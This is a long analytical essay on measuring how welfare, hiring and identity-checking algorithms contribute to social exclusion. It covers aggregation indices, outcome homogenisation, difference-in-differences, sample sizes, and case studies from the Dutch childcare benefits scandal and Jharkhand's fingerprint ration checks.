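People who have faced a false accusation may stop cooperating with the office that made it, for example by leaving its letters unopened or not applying for the next benefit. This withdrawal differs from the SCP's definition of normative integration, but it overlaps with not voting, one of the signs the researchers list. Including it also helps an auditor consider whether a change in behaviour resulted from what an institution did.

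The main argument against using trust as a measure is that distrust can be reasonable. A claimant who no longer believes an office that wrongly accused her has learned from experience, and an audit should not count her distrust as a defect in her. High trust doesn't prove good treatment either, since an office can keep people's trust by hiding its mistakes.

Literature searches have found no survey or panel study that followed trust among people whom a welfare system had wrongly accused. Amnesty International questions Denmark's reputation for a welfare system built on trust, but did not measure trust. Its closest evidence comes from the husband whose wife lived in a nursing home, who said that "our relationship with the municipality was at a very low point". His account makes the effect plausible but cannot show how common it is or how long it lasts.

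A general survey would reach too few wrongly accused people to fill this gap, and many of them may not know that software was involved. Copenhagen tells people by letter that the authorities selected them through a "registry comparison", and an official said recipients often phone to ask what such terms mean. Danish law does not require authorities to say that an algorithm selected a case. A question about trust in algorithms would therefore miss people who had lost trust in the municipality.

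An auditor would do better to start from the office's list of closed cases and ask about actions as well as feelings, such as whether people still report changes in their circumstances, would apply again, or have avoided a benefit they needed. Suppose that 80 of 100 claimants who were never accused would apply again, but only 60 of 100 similar claimants who were accused and then cleared. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so even a survey this small could detect it. The survey would miss people who refuse to answer because they distrust the office, which would probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

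### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of social scoring since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(c), nobody may use an AI system to evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

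Amnesty International argues that the Danish models meet this description. The agency reruns them monthly, and Amnesty International says the scores rate people's trustworthiness. The data on marital status, travel and citizenship come from other parts of government, and the people selected face investigation. The agency denies that this is social scoring, saying its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and comply with the law, but it gave Amnesty International no detailed evidence.

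Neither position is convincing for every input. Whether someone is married plainly matters to a supplement for single people, even though civil registrars did not record marriages to detect benefit fraud. Using the size of a flat is harder to defend. The Act does not define a social score, so much depends on how closely the data must relate to the decision.

The European Commission addressed this in guidelines it published in February 2025, after Amnesty International's report. Under the guidelines, a welfare agency probably breaks the ban if it estimates fraud risk from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. An agency may use relevant, lawfully collected data to check claims. Amnesty International had asked for a broader statement that the ban covers all risk scoring with discriminatory outcomes. The guidelines do not settle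 whether a crowded flat is relevant to a pensioner's relationship status, and they are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide how the ban applies.

The ban also leaves out much that an auditor should examine. It applies only to AI systems, so it does not cover a caseworker who penalises an unusual family without using one. It also generally does not affect otherwise lawful scoring for a specific purpose, such as a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay a loan. Other duties under the Act may still apply to a welfare model that the ban does not cover.

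Scoring could also emerge from the interaction of several AI agents, even if none of them has that task. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario of such "implicit social scoring" in social welfare. The scenario is a thought experiment, but it gives auditors a reason to examine what AI systems pass on to each other.

In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited uses of AI (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections covered telemarketing and other fields and found nothing unlawful, according to Computerworld's *Morgen-briefing* (2026). There is no sign that the inspectors looked at Udbetaling Danmark, so the result does not settle the dispute over its models. Later that month Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported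 on a draft law that would make it easier for Danish authorities to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics object that the draft is not clear enough about how people will keep control, and one expert said that it "invites illegal practice".

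## Disadvantage that accumulates across dimensions and systems

A claimant who no longer opens the welfare office's letters may also be behind on the rent and seeing less of her friends. In the Dutch model, these problems amount to social exclusion because one person has all of them. Three claimants with one problem each would not be excluded under the stricter definition. Separate percentages for each dimension cannot distinguish these two situations, so an auditor needs a way to combine the dimensions for each person.

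### Adding up scores or counting shortfalls

A weighted index turns a person's scores into a single number, so a good score on one dimension offsets a bad score on another. A counting rule sets a threshold on each dimension and counts how many thresholds the person fails to meet.

An averaged index and a counting rule can identify different people as excluded. For example, on a scale where higher scores mean more exclusion, a woman scores 2.5 on material deprivation, 2.0 on social rights, −1.5 on social participation and −1.0 on normative integration, for an average of 0.5. A man scores 1.2 on all four, so his average is 1.2. An index with a cut-off of 1.0 counts only the man as excluded. A counting rule with a threshold of 1.5 on each dimension would count two dimensions for the woman and none for the man.

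Counting suits an audit better than an index does, because an index can credit the same help twice. If a friend lends the woman her rent, she has no arrears, so her deprivation score is already lower, and the index also gives her credit for having the friend. It also makes an organisation's wrongful refusals look less harmful when the people it refused have generous families. An index does account for the way friends make hardship easier to bear, and it is still useful for finding people like the man, who are moderately badly off in every respect.

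### How Statistics Netherlands arrives at 4.2%

Statistics Netherlands' figure of 4.2% for people who lag behind on at least two dimensions comes from a European survey of income and living conditions. The agency added questions on exclusion to the survey in 2010. The survey had 10,124 Dutch respondents.

In *Sociale uitsluiting, beschrijvende analyses*, Coumans (2012) adds up each person's answers on a dimension and uses the sum to give the person a score from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). The person's scores on the four dimensions are then added to give a total between 0 and 12, and anyone with 10 or more is classified as excluded. Coumans chose 10 because it is the lowest total that requires the worst score on at least two dimensions.

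Many people who meet the definition have a lower total. Someone in the worst category on two dimensions and the best on the other two scores 6, and someone in the worst category on three and the best on the fourth still scores only 9. About 125 respondents had the second pattern, and the rule counted none of them as excluded. A man with no money, poor housing and hardly any social life would not count as excluded if he strongly disapproved of littering and fare dodging, which this survey uses, among other items, to measure normative integration.

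Coumans's tables imply that a pure count would give at least 14%. For example, people with a total of 8 can be in the worst category on at most two dimensions, but the shares of them in that category on the four dimensions add up to 161%, so at least 61% must be in it on two dimensions. An auditor who counts shortfalls directly and compares the result with the national 4.2% would find an alarming difference even if the system had done no harm.

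Coumans also defends the cut-off with data on health. The share of people in good health drops from 66% at a total of 9 to 55% at 10. The drop between 11 and 12 is larger, from 53% to 35%, but only 59 people scored 12. These data support the view that exclusion worsens as disadvantages add up, but they do not show that it begins at 10.

### Equal rates with different overlaps

Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 10% fall short on each dimension. If the shortfalls never overlap, 400 people have one each and nobody has two. If they are independent, the share of people with two or more is

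1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052

which is about 52 people. If they coincide completely, 100 people fall short on everything and the other 900 on nothing. The four separate rates are 10% in every case.

Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a measure for this kind of problem. It uses one set of cut-offs to decide whether a person is deprived in each respect, and another cut-off to decide how many deprivations make the person poor. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the remaining steps. The researcher works out the share of the population above the second cut-off (H) and the average share of all possible deprivations that those people have (A). The measure is then

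M0 = H × A

With equal weights and a cut-off of two dimensions, the town gives these results:

| How the shortfalls overlap | People with two or more | H | A | M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| As often as chance predicts | 52 | 0.052 | 0.52 | 0.027 |
| In pairs | 200 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Completely | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

M0 reflects changes that a simple headcount does not. If ten of the 52 people in the second row each become deprived in one more dimension, H stays the same but M0 rises by 0.0025. However, M0 can be the same for different patterns of exclusion, as the third row shows. If 100 people lack money and social rights while another 100 lack company and normative integration, M0 is the same as when 100 people lack all four. An auditor should therefore publish H and A as well.

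The first row is more troubling, because M0 is zero even though 400 people have a shortfall. Alkire and Foster's method excludes, by design, the deprivations of people below the second cut-off, since it is meant to describe the poor. An organisation under audit could misuse that zero to claim it had harmed nobody. The separate rates need to appear next to M0 to prevent this.

In the Dutch survey, the four dimensions overlap more than they would by chance. On social rights, 7.8% of people are in the worst category, compared with 21.4% on material deprivation and 23.4% each on participation and normative integration. If the dimensions were unrelated, about 9 of the 9,328 people with complete scores would be in the worst category on all four, but 59 were.

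### When several systems refuse the same person

The same arithmetic applies when several systems make decisions about one person. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offer. If each rejects a different pair, all ten get at least one offer. Toups and colleagues point out that a first offer usually matters much more to a person than a second, a difference that an average error rate cannot show.

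Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this problem outcome homogenisation: the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it for individuals by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently:

homogenisation = observed share failed by all / (error rate 1 × error rate 2 × …)

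A value of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce. In the hiring example with the same two rejected candidates, the value is 0.20 / (0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20), or 25.

The researchers suspected that systems built from shared components would fail the same people. To test this, they trained several models on either the same records or separate records from the same source, using data on German borrowers and from the US census. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation, the tendency of the models to fail the same people, although error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, the effect was consistently stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which the homogenisation values stayed close to 1. Comparing error rates by race could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

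Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable effects. In a test on celebrity photographs, models built from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. Two organisations that use the same underlying model may make different mistakes, so an auditor has to compare their decisions.

Toups and colleagues analysed tests from 2020 to 2022 of commercial systems that recognised facial emotions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text. In all 11 datasets, the three competing systems failed on the same items more often than would be expected by chance. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If these errors had been independent, all three systems would have misunderstood 2.7% of the recordings, but they all misunderstood 12.9%. Someone whose voice all three misunderstood could not solve the problem by switching to another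 of these products.

When one system improved, items that both competitors had also failed on made up only 10% of those it newly got right, although they made up 27% of those it could have improved on. The products are old, and the items were recordings, pictures and texts, so these percentages do not measure how many people today's systems fail.

Some recordings may also simply be harder to understand, which would make independence an unrealistic standard. Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging, and that people had no trouble labelling the faces that every system got wrong. That is a fair defence of the measure, but a high value is still not enough to tell why the systems fail together. In a comparison on skin disease, dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same cases even more than the models did, but only the models' results were more uniform for darker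 skin than for lighter skin.

### Hiring through a shared vendor

Researchers have studied repeated rejection most closely in hiring, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. A federal lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns such software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. In July 2024 the judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

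A person can be rejected by 100 employers without a common cause. If each employer independently interviewed 5% of its applicants, about one person in 170 would still get no interview after 100 applications (0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006). To tell bad luck from a shared fault, an auditor needs results for many applicants across many employers.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such data from pymetrics, a company whose online games are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. On average, it did not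 recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Independent decisions at the average rate would have produced roughly 3% (0.418⁴). Among those who applied for ten, 4% received none. One likely reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once was assessed on the same results by every employer for most of a year.

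The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from employers using the same vendor. The comparison probably exaggerates the vendor's effect, because Kline's team designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who shared no software would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

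A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited applicants to jobs like those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

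The study also shows how pooling results can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people, a ratio of 0.90 that passes the four-fifths test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. New York's guidance on bias audits lets a vendor pool data from several employers, so an audit that does this could miss these failures. The true number of affected positions is probably higher, because most applicants had not stated their race.

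### Language models as screeners

Employers can all reject the same applicants even when they use different language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used one model's ranking, 75% would have got none, because the same quarter would have received every invitation.

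Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for that job, so the figure is not an error rate. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones will not necessarily disagree more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Recent tests have also found that language models react to things unrelated to ability. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the models best at recognising strong candidates reversed a large share of their decisions when researchers reworded résumés without changing the applicants' qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared résumés in pairs, and all chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.

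Faults caused by the order of résumés accumulate differently from faults caused by their wording. The order of two résumés will usually vary from one employer to the next, so an applicant who loses out once may benefit the next time. But the wording of a résumé stays the same, so if a widely used model scores it poorly, the applicant may get the same unfavourable result from every employer that uses the model and never learn that a rewrite would have helped.

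### Who ends up without a job

Shared screening does not necessarily leave more people unemployed. If 30 employers each have one vacancy and 60 people apply, 30 will not get a job whichever software the employers use. When Kim and colleagues simulated this situation, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Sharing a model could therefore reduce the disadvantage of people who have time for only a few applications.

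*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on which candidates ultimately get jobs. This is the right question for a labour market, but the outcome can still be bad for particular people. The paper describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected by firms that turned out to use the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that employers can also make worse hiring decisions overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them separately.

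In the Dutch model, unemployment is only a risk factor, so none of these rejections is a shortfall in itself. An auditor of hiring software would have to follow the rejected applicants to see whether they later fell into arrears or became isolated.

Welfare offices, banks and housing associations directly affect a dimension of exclusion. The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to their mistakes, because approving one person does not require refusing another. Suppose three of these organisations each wrongly refuse 5% of the same 10,000 people. If the errors are independent, about 70 people are refused at least twice. If all three rely on the same faulty identity record, 500 people may be refused three times, although each organisation's own audit still shows a wrongful refusal rate of 5%.

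Benefits, banking and housing all belong to social rights, so a person refused by a system in each area still falls short on only one dimension. For each person, the auditor should count both the systems that refused them and the dimensions on which they fall short. Someone with three refusals and one shortfall may be close to losing much more, and is worth interviewing again six months later.

### Cut-offs, weights and linked records

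Any count of excluded people depends on choices, including how many shortfalls to require. A rule that requires only one includes too many people. Laparra, Zugasti Mutilva and García Lautre (2021), in *The Multidimensional Conception of Social Exclusion and the Aggregation Dilemma*, cite British research in which 76% of the population had at least one sign of exclusion and 10% had five or more. Requiring a shortfall on every dimension leaves out too many people, because someone who is destitute but has one good friend would not be counted.

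The choice of cut-off can reverse a finding. With Coumans's cut-off of 10, people aged 75 or over are much less likely to be excluded than the average adult (1.5% against 4.2%). With a cut-off of 5, they are more likely to be excluded (62% against 54%). People with a non-Western migration background have an above-average rate at every cut-off from 5 to 10, so that finding depends much less on the choice. An auditor should choose the main cut-off before seeing the results and also publish the results for the other cut-offs.

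Choosing weights raises the same difficulty. The Spanish foundation FOESSA gives rare problems more weight, reasoning that they are usually severe. Coumans rejected this approach because a problem affecting 1% of people would weigh 50 times as much as one affecting half, and could decide the result almost alone. Chile's official poverty measure gives 10% of the weight to networks and social cohesion and 22.5% to each of its other four dimensions. Laparra and colleagues doubt that such policy priorities reflect how exclusion works. Equal weights are also a choice, but they are easy to understand and hard to adjust in an organisation's favour.

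A single total also hides which dimension has changed. According to Coumans, exclusion among young people mostly reflects material deprivation and weaker norms, while among older people it mostly reflects low participation. Researchers can see such differences by splitting M0 by dimension. Say 100 people in the town lack money and social rights. The welfare office restores their benefits, but they are still in debt and have lost touch with their friends. M0 is 0.05 before and after, but the breakdown shows that low participation has replaced the lack of social rights as half of the total.

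The hardest requirement to meet is that all the information must concern the same people. If an auditor knows only that the rate on each of the four dimensions is 10%, the number of people in the town with two or more shortfalls could be anything from 0 to 200. Comparing groups is a poor substitute, since the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues found little overlap by race where overlap among individuals was much greater. A single questionnaire solves the problem for the four dimensions because each respondent answers all the questions.

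Linking the decisions of several organisations is more difficult. The pymetrics researchers could do it because a single vendor had given every applicant an identification number. Separate organisations would have to match their records, at the risk of false matches like those that led to families in Telangana losing their ration cards. A combined list of people whom several organisations had refused could also become a blacklist. A statistics office could match the records more safely by releasing only totals, as in the Dutch selectivity scan. Where that is impossible, the auditor can ask people which organisations have refused them, but will miss any decisions those people never heard about.

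## Separating a system's effect from existing disadvantage

A complete list of who refused a person and what that person lacks would not show that the refusals caused the shortfalls. The SCP's index describes people's condition, but an auditor has to determine what a system changed. The people a welfare model flags are often badly off beforehand. In 2016, about a third of adults without work or on benefits in the largest Dutch cities were above the index's cut-off for exclusion, so if an auditor found that 35% of the claimants flagged by a fraud model there were excluded, the model might not have harmed anyone.

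A low exclusion rate also doesn't prove that a system is harmless. Suppose a bank's software wrongly closes the accounts of well-off customers, and exclusion among them rises from 1% to 3%. The rate has tripled but is still below the national rate of 5%.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Measuring the same people before and after helps, but their lives can get worse for other reasons, such as a recession. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group. Say exclusion rises from 12% to 18% among people a system affected, and from 9% to 11% among similar people it did not affect:

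effect = (18 − 12) − (11 − 9) = 4 percentage points

An auditor who compared the groups only after the system started would report a gap of 7 points, but 3 of those points already existed beforehand. An auditor who tracked only the affected people would report a rise of 6 points, but the comparison group suggests that 2 of those points would have occurred anyway.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the system. Nobody can observe whether that is true, and it can fail in several ways:

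- A model that reacts to a sudden loss of income selects people whose situation is already getting worse. If exclusion among them would have risen by 5 points anyway, the real effect is 1 point. If they were at a low point and about to recover, the real effect is more than 4.
- Something else may happen to only one group, for example if rents rise in the neighbourhoods where most of the affected people live.
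- The system may also harm the comparison group. A woman who loses her benefit may borrow from a sister who belongs to that group, which makes the effect look smaller.

The estimated effect also depends on the scale used. The comparison group's rate rose by 2 points, or 22%. If the affected group's rate would also have risen by 22% without the system, it would have reached 14.7%, and the system's effect would be 3.3 points. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier years.

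When a system covers a whole city, an auditor may not find any single city that makes a good comparison. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (2025) faces this problem in studying Rx Kids, a cash programme for families with newborns in Flint, Michigan. It uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights other cities to build a combined comparison for Flint. It then compares how allegations of child maltreatment during the first six months of life changed in Flint and in the combined comparison. An auditor could use the same method for a city that introduces a fraud model, if enough other cities have not introduced one.

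A threshold can also provide a comparison. Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56. Applicants who scored 0.57 probably differed little from those who scored 0.55, so a later gap between them would most likely come from the investigation. This works only for people close to the threshold, who may be few.

### How many people an auditor needs

Small effects require large samples. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

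n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 7%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The auditor needs about 2,200 completed questionnaires in each group. At the 33% response rate of the 2016 city health surveys, this means inviting about 6,700 people per group. Personal interviews may have a higher response rate. Vrooman and colleagues interviewed 48% of the adults they approached for a study of childhood poverty, and at that rate about 4,600 invitations per group would be enough. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require only about 430 completed questionnaires per group.

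Difference-in-differences needs more respondents because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If the auditor surveyed 1,000 different people for each percentage in the example above, the estimate of 4 points would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points. The auditor could not rule out that the system had no effect, or that it had raised exclusion by 8 points. Interviewing the same people twice would usually narrow the margin.

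### Child protection after the childcare benefits scandal

Statistics Netherlands ran into most of these problems when it studied families affected by the childcare benefits scandal. According to the Dutch justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie JenV, 2023), these families were on average four times as likely as others to have a child placed under supervision or guardianship. A court limits the parents' authority under supervision and ends it under guardianship. The inspectorate wanted to know whether the scandal had caused the difference.

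CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) describes how the statisticians chose which victims to include in their comparison. The government had recognised more than 25,000 victims by July 2022, but officials had reviewed the whole file and established when the first wrongful correction took place for only about 7,500. For 4,885 of these, that correction took place between 2012 and 2018, the years for which there were enough data on child protection. The statisticians also left out people who had received no childcare benefit in the year of the correction or the five years before it, because they could not find a good comparison for them. This left 4,100 victims.

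They first compared these parents with about 1.26 million others who had received the benefit in the same years. The two groups were very different before anything went wrong. Of the affected parents, 44% had household incomes in the lowest fifth, compared with 11% of the others, and 53% had their first child before the age of 25, compared with 12%. About 3% already had a child protection measure in the family, compared with less than 1%.

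#### Finding similar families

The statisticians then looked for one unaffected parent to match each affected one. They examined 29 characteristics and kept those related both to being affected and to child protection. They used ten of these to calculate a propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with those characteristics was affected.

The published coefficients show how far apart these chances were. The score is about 20% for a single mother of Surinamese origin with a low income and little education who had her first child before 25, received childcare benefit in three of the six years and was in default on her health insurance. It is about 0.05% for an applicant of Dutch origin with a partner, a high income, a degree, a first child after 25 and the same three years of benefit.

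The statisticians matched each parent to the person with the closest score among those with the same origin, number of children and selection year. They found a match for all 4,100 parents, and no significant differences remained between the two groups on the characteristics used for matching.

#### What the comparison found

The coefficients in the report's annex imply these percentages of families with a measure:

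| | Year before | At any time in the three years after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected families | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.4 points |
| Matched families | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.3 points |

Both figures rise mainly because the later period is three times as long. In any single year, the share among affected families stayed between 2.5% and 3%. The estimated effect of the scandal is 0.1 percentage points, which is easily explained by chance. CBS also found no significant effect among low-income families, single parents or people with a migration background.

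The fourfold gap therefore came largely from disadvantages that these families already had. The scandal may still have had an effect, because the study's standard error is 0.6 points and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 1.3. A rise of that size would mean that about 50 more of the 4,100 families had a measure, roughly a third more than without the scandal.

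The original report claimed too much on this point. One heading stated that being affected "does not" increase the chance of a measure, and Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, repeated this to parliament. On 22 January 2023 three members of parliament, Kwint, Azarkan and Omtzigt (2023), in *Verzoek extra expert (prof. Richard Gill) bij gesprek over uithuisplaatsingen*, asked a parliamentary committee to hear Richard Gill, a professor with important reservations about the study. Eight days later Statistics Netherlands changed three headings to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. Inspectie JenV adopted the new wording and noted that the report's content had not changed.

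#### Why the effect could be larger

Some weaknesses of the study would tend to hide an effect. The study counts from the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's files, but a family may have felt nothing until the authority collected the money, perhaps years later. The statisticians also did not know how much each family had to repay, so someone who owed €1,500 counted the same as someone who owed €50,000.

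The comparison group may also have contained victims. The statisticians removed households with a recognised victim, but the government recognised over 15,000 more victims after July 2022. Matching makes this problem worse because it selects people who were likely to have been affected.

The outcome also covered only court-ordered measures and did not single out removals, where a child goes to live elsewhere. According to Weerwind, Statistics Netherlands had no reliable figures on placements that parents had formally agreed to. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he could not estimate how many removals the scandal had caused, because the group was too small.

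A government-appointed commission later examined interviews and case files and reached a very different conclusion. According to a summary by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the scandal had damaged family life so badly in almost all the families the commission spoke to that a child was eventually removed. The commission thought these removals would probably not have happened if someone had brought the scandal's effects under control earlier.

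Both findings can be true. If the scandal led to a court measure in 40 of the 4,100 families, the statistical study would probably not have detected it, but interviewers could have learned from those 40 families how the debt led to the court. However, the commission spoke to families who had lost a child, so its interviews cannot show how often the scandal had this result. They are also weaker evidence than the statistical study of what would have happened without the scandal.

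The annexes to Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) give another reason for caution, which is that Statistics Netherlands refused to supply data to the commission in January 2025, partly because no reliable starting date for the harm was available. Statistics Netherlands' own study had depended on a starting date that it called the best available indication.

Child protection is not one of the SCP's four dimensions, and Statistics Netherlands did not examine debts, relationships or health. Its result is therefore not evidence that the scandal left families no more socially excluded than before.

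### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

With random assignment, researchers don't need to search for similar families. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied stricter identity checks for subsidised food in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand. Under the new rules, someone from each household had to scan a fingerprint at the ration shop, and a device checked it against Aadhaar, the national identity system.

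The state introduced the requirement in some sub-districts before others, in random order. About 15 million beneficiaries lived in these sub-districts. Because the order was random, the early and late sub-districts should have been alike on average, including in ways nobody had measured. The comparison areas kept the older rules, so the experiment measures the effect of stricter checks, not the effect of having any checks at all.

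The requirement did not reduce leakage, the food the government pays for but beneficiaries never receive. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. People who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less. An auditor who looked only at the average would have largely missed this loss, because most people had registered.

The state then began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a dealer still had stock according to the records, the state sent less. Dealers who had already sold that stock illegally then had too little for their customers. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

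Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* contains an objection by the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors that summaries of the study wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that leakage had fallen. They are right about the experiment, since fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. Leakage fell with the later reform, and the evidence for this comes from comparing periods before and after the change, which is weaker than a randomised comparison. Still, a sharp fall just as the rules changed is a good reason to think that the new rules contributed.

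The study covers access to social rights, but not how many people went hungry or borrowed money. An auditor could add the SCP's questions to a trial like this at little extra cost, because the hard part is getting a government to agree to randomise the order of the rollout. Many governments introduce systems in stages anyway, so randomising the order need not delay the programme.

### Which comparison to make

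The size of an effect depends on what the auditor compares the system with. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop benefits, putting 300 of 10,000 claimants into arrears each year. When a model takes over the selection, the number falls to 250. If the office kept paying people during investigations, only 50 would fall into arrears.

The model and the procedure around it put 250 people into arrears who would not be there if there were no checks. The model puts 50 fewer people into arrears than the caseworkers would, but the better procedure would prevent 200 of the cases that now occur.

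When an office is deciding whether to keep the model, the auditor should compare it with what the office would do without it. Amsterdam, for example, went back to caseworkers. Comparing the model with no checks is useful if the office might stop checking, but the auditor then has to count people who run up large debts because nobody notices an overpayment. Comparing it with a better procedure matters most for judging the organisation, because it shows how much harm the organisation could have avoided. This comparison is also the easiest to manipulate, since critics can always imagine a perfect system, so the auditor should use only alternatives that another office has put into practice or that this one could afford.

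Compensation requires a different standard. If an office wrongly stopped a claimant's benefit, she is entitled to what a correct decision would have given her, even if the model made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

### Model, official and law

Even a reliable estimate of a system's effect covers everything that happened to people after the system selected them. In the childcare benefits scandal, that included officials' decisions to stop payments and the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Suppose 90 families ended up in arrears, but only 60 would have if the office had picked applications at random, 20 if officials had kept paying during the review, and 30 if parents had owed only the disputed amount.

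Each of these changes alone would have prevented harm to 30, 70 and 60 families respectively. These numbers add up to 160, although only 90 families were in arrears, because some families would have been spared by any of the changes. It therefore makes no sense to attribute a percentage of the harm to the model and the rest to the law. An auditor can instead report how much harm each party could have prevented on its own.

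A change in practice sometimes reveals a system's effect. Among the victims whose files officials had fully reviewed, the number newly affected fell from 890 in 2015 to 530 in 2016 and 270 in 2018. Until mid-2016 the tax authority could stop payments before assessing the evidence, and CBS thinks a policy change around that time probably contributed to the fall.

European data protection law generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In its 2026 letter to parliament, Ministerie van BZK explains that risk selection falls outside this ban if it only determines which files staff examine and staff intervene meaningfully before anything happens to the person. The agencies questioned for the ministry said that an employee always intervenes in this way. This makes the official answerable for the decision, but it does not show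 that the official judges the case independently of the model's output.

An auditor can test whether a model influences officials' decisions as well as which files they review. The auditor gives one group of officials a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen files with the flags hidden, and gives another group the same files with the flags visible. If the second group finds fault with the flagged files more often, the flags are influencing their decisions.

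### What the law allows auditors to link

Most of these comparisons require combining a list of selected people with records on income, debt or health. Dutch law lets Statistics Netherlands do this for statistical research, under strict conditions. For the child protection study, the agency replaced citizens' identification numbers with a meaningless key, restricted access to the files, asked its ethics committee for advice and withheld any figures small enough to identify someone.

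CBS's *Zienswijze op Amendement lid Omtzigt* (2023), a letter to the minister, explains that neither the agency nor outside researchers who work with its data may release results that can be traced to a person or household. Reading case files is also not part of the agency's legal task. An auditor who works through the agency might therefore learn that a system had pushed 50 families into debt but be unable to tell anyone which families needed help.

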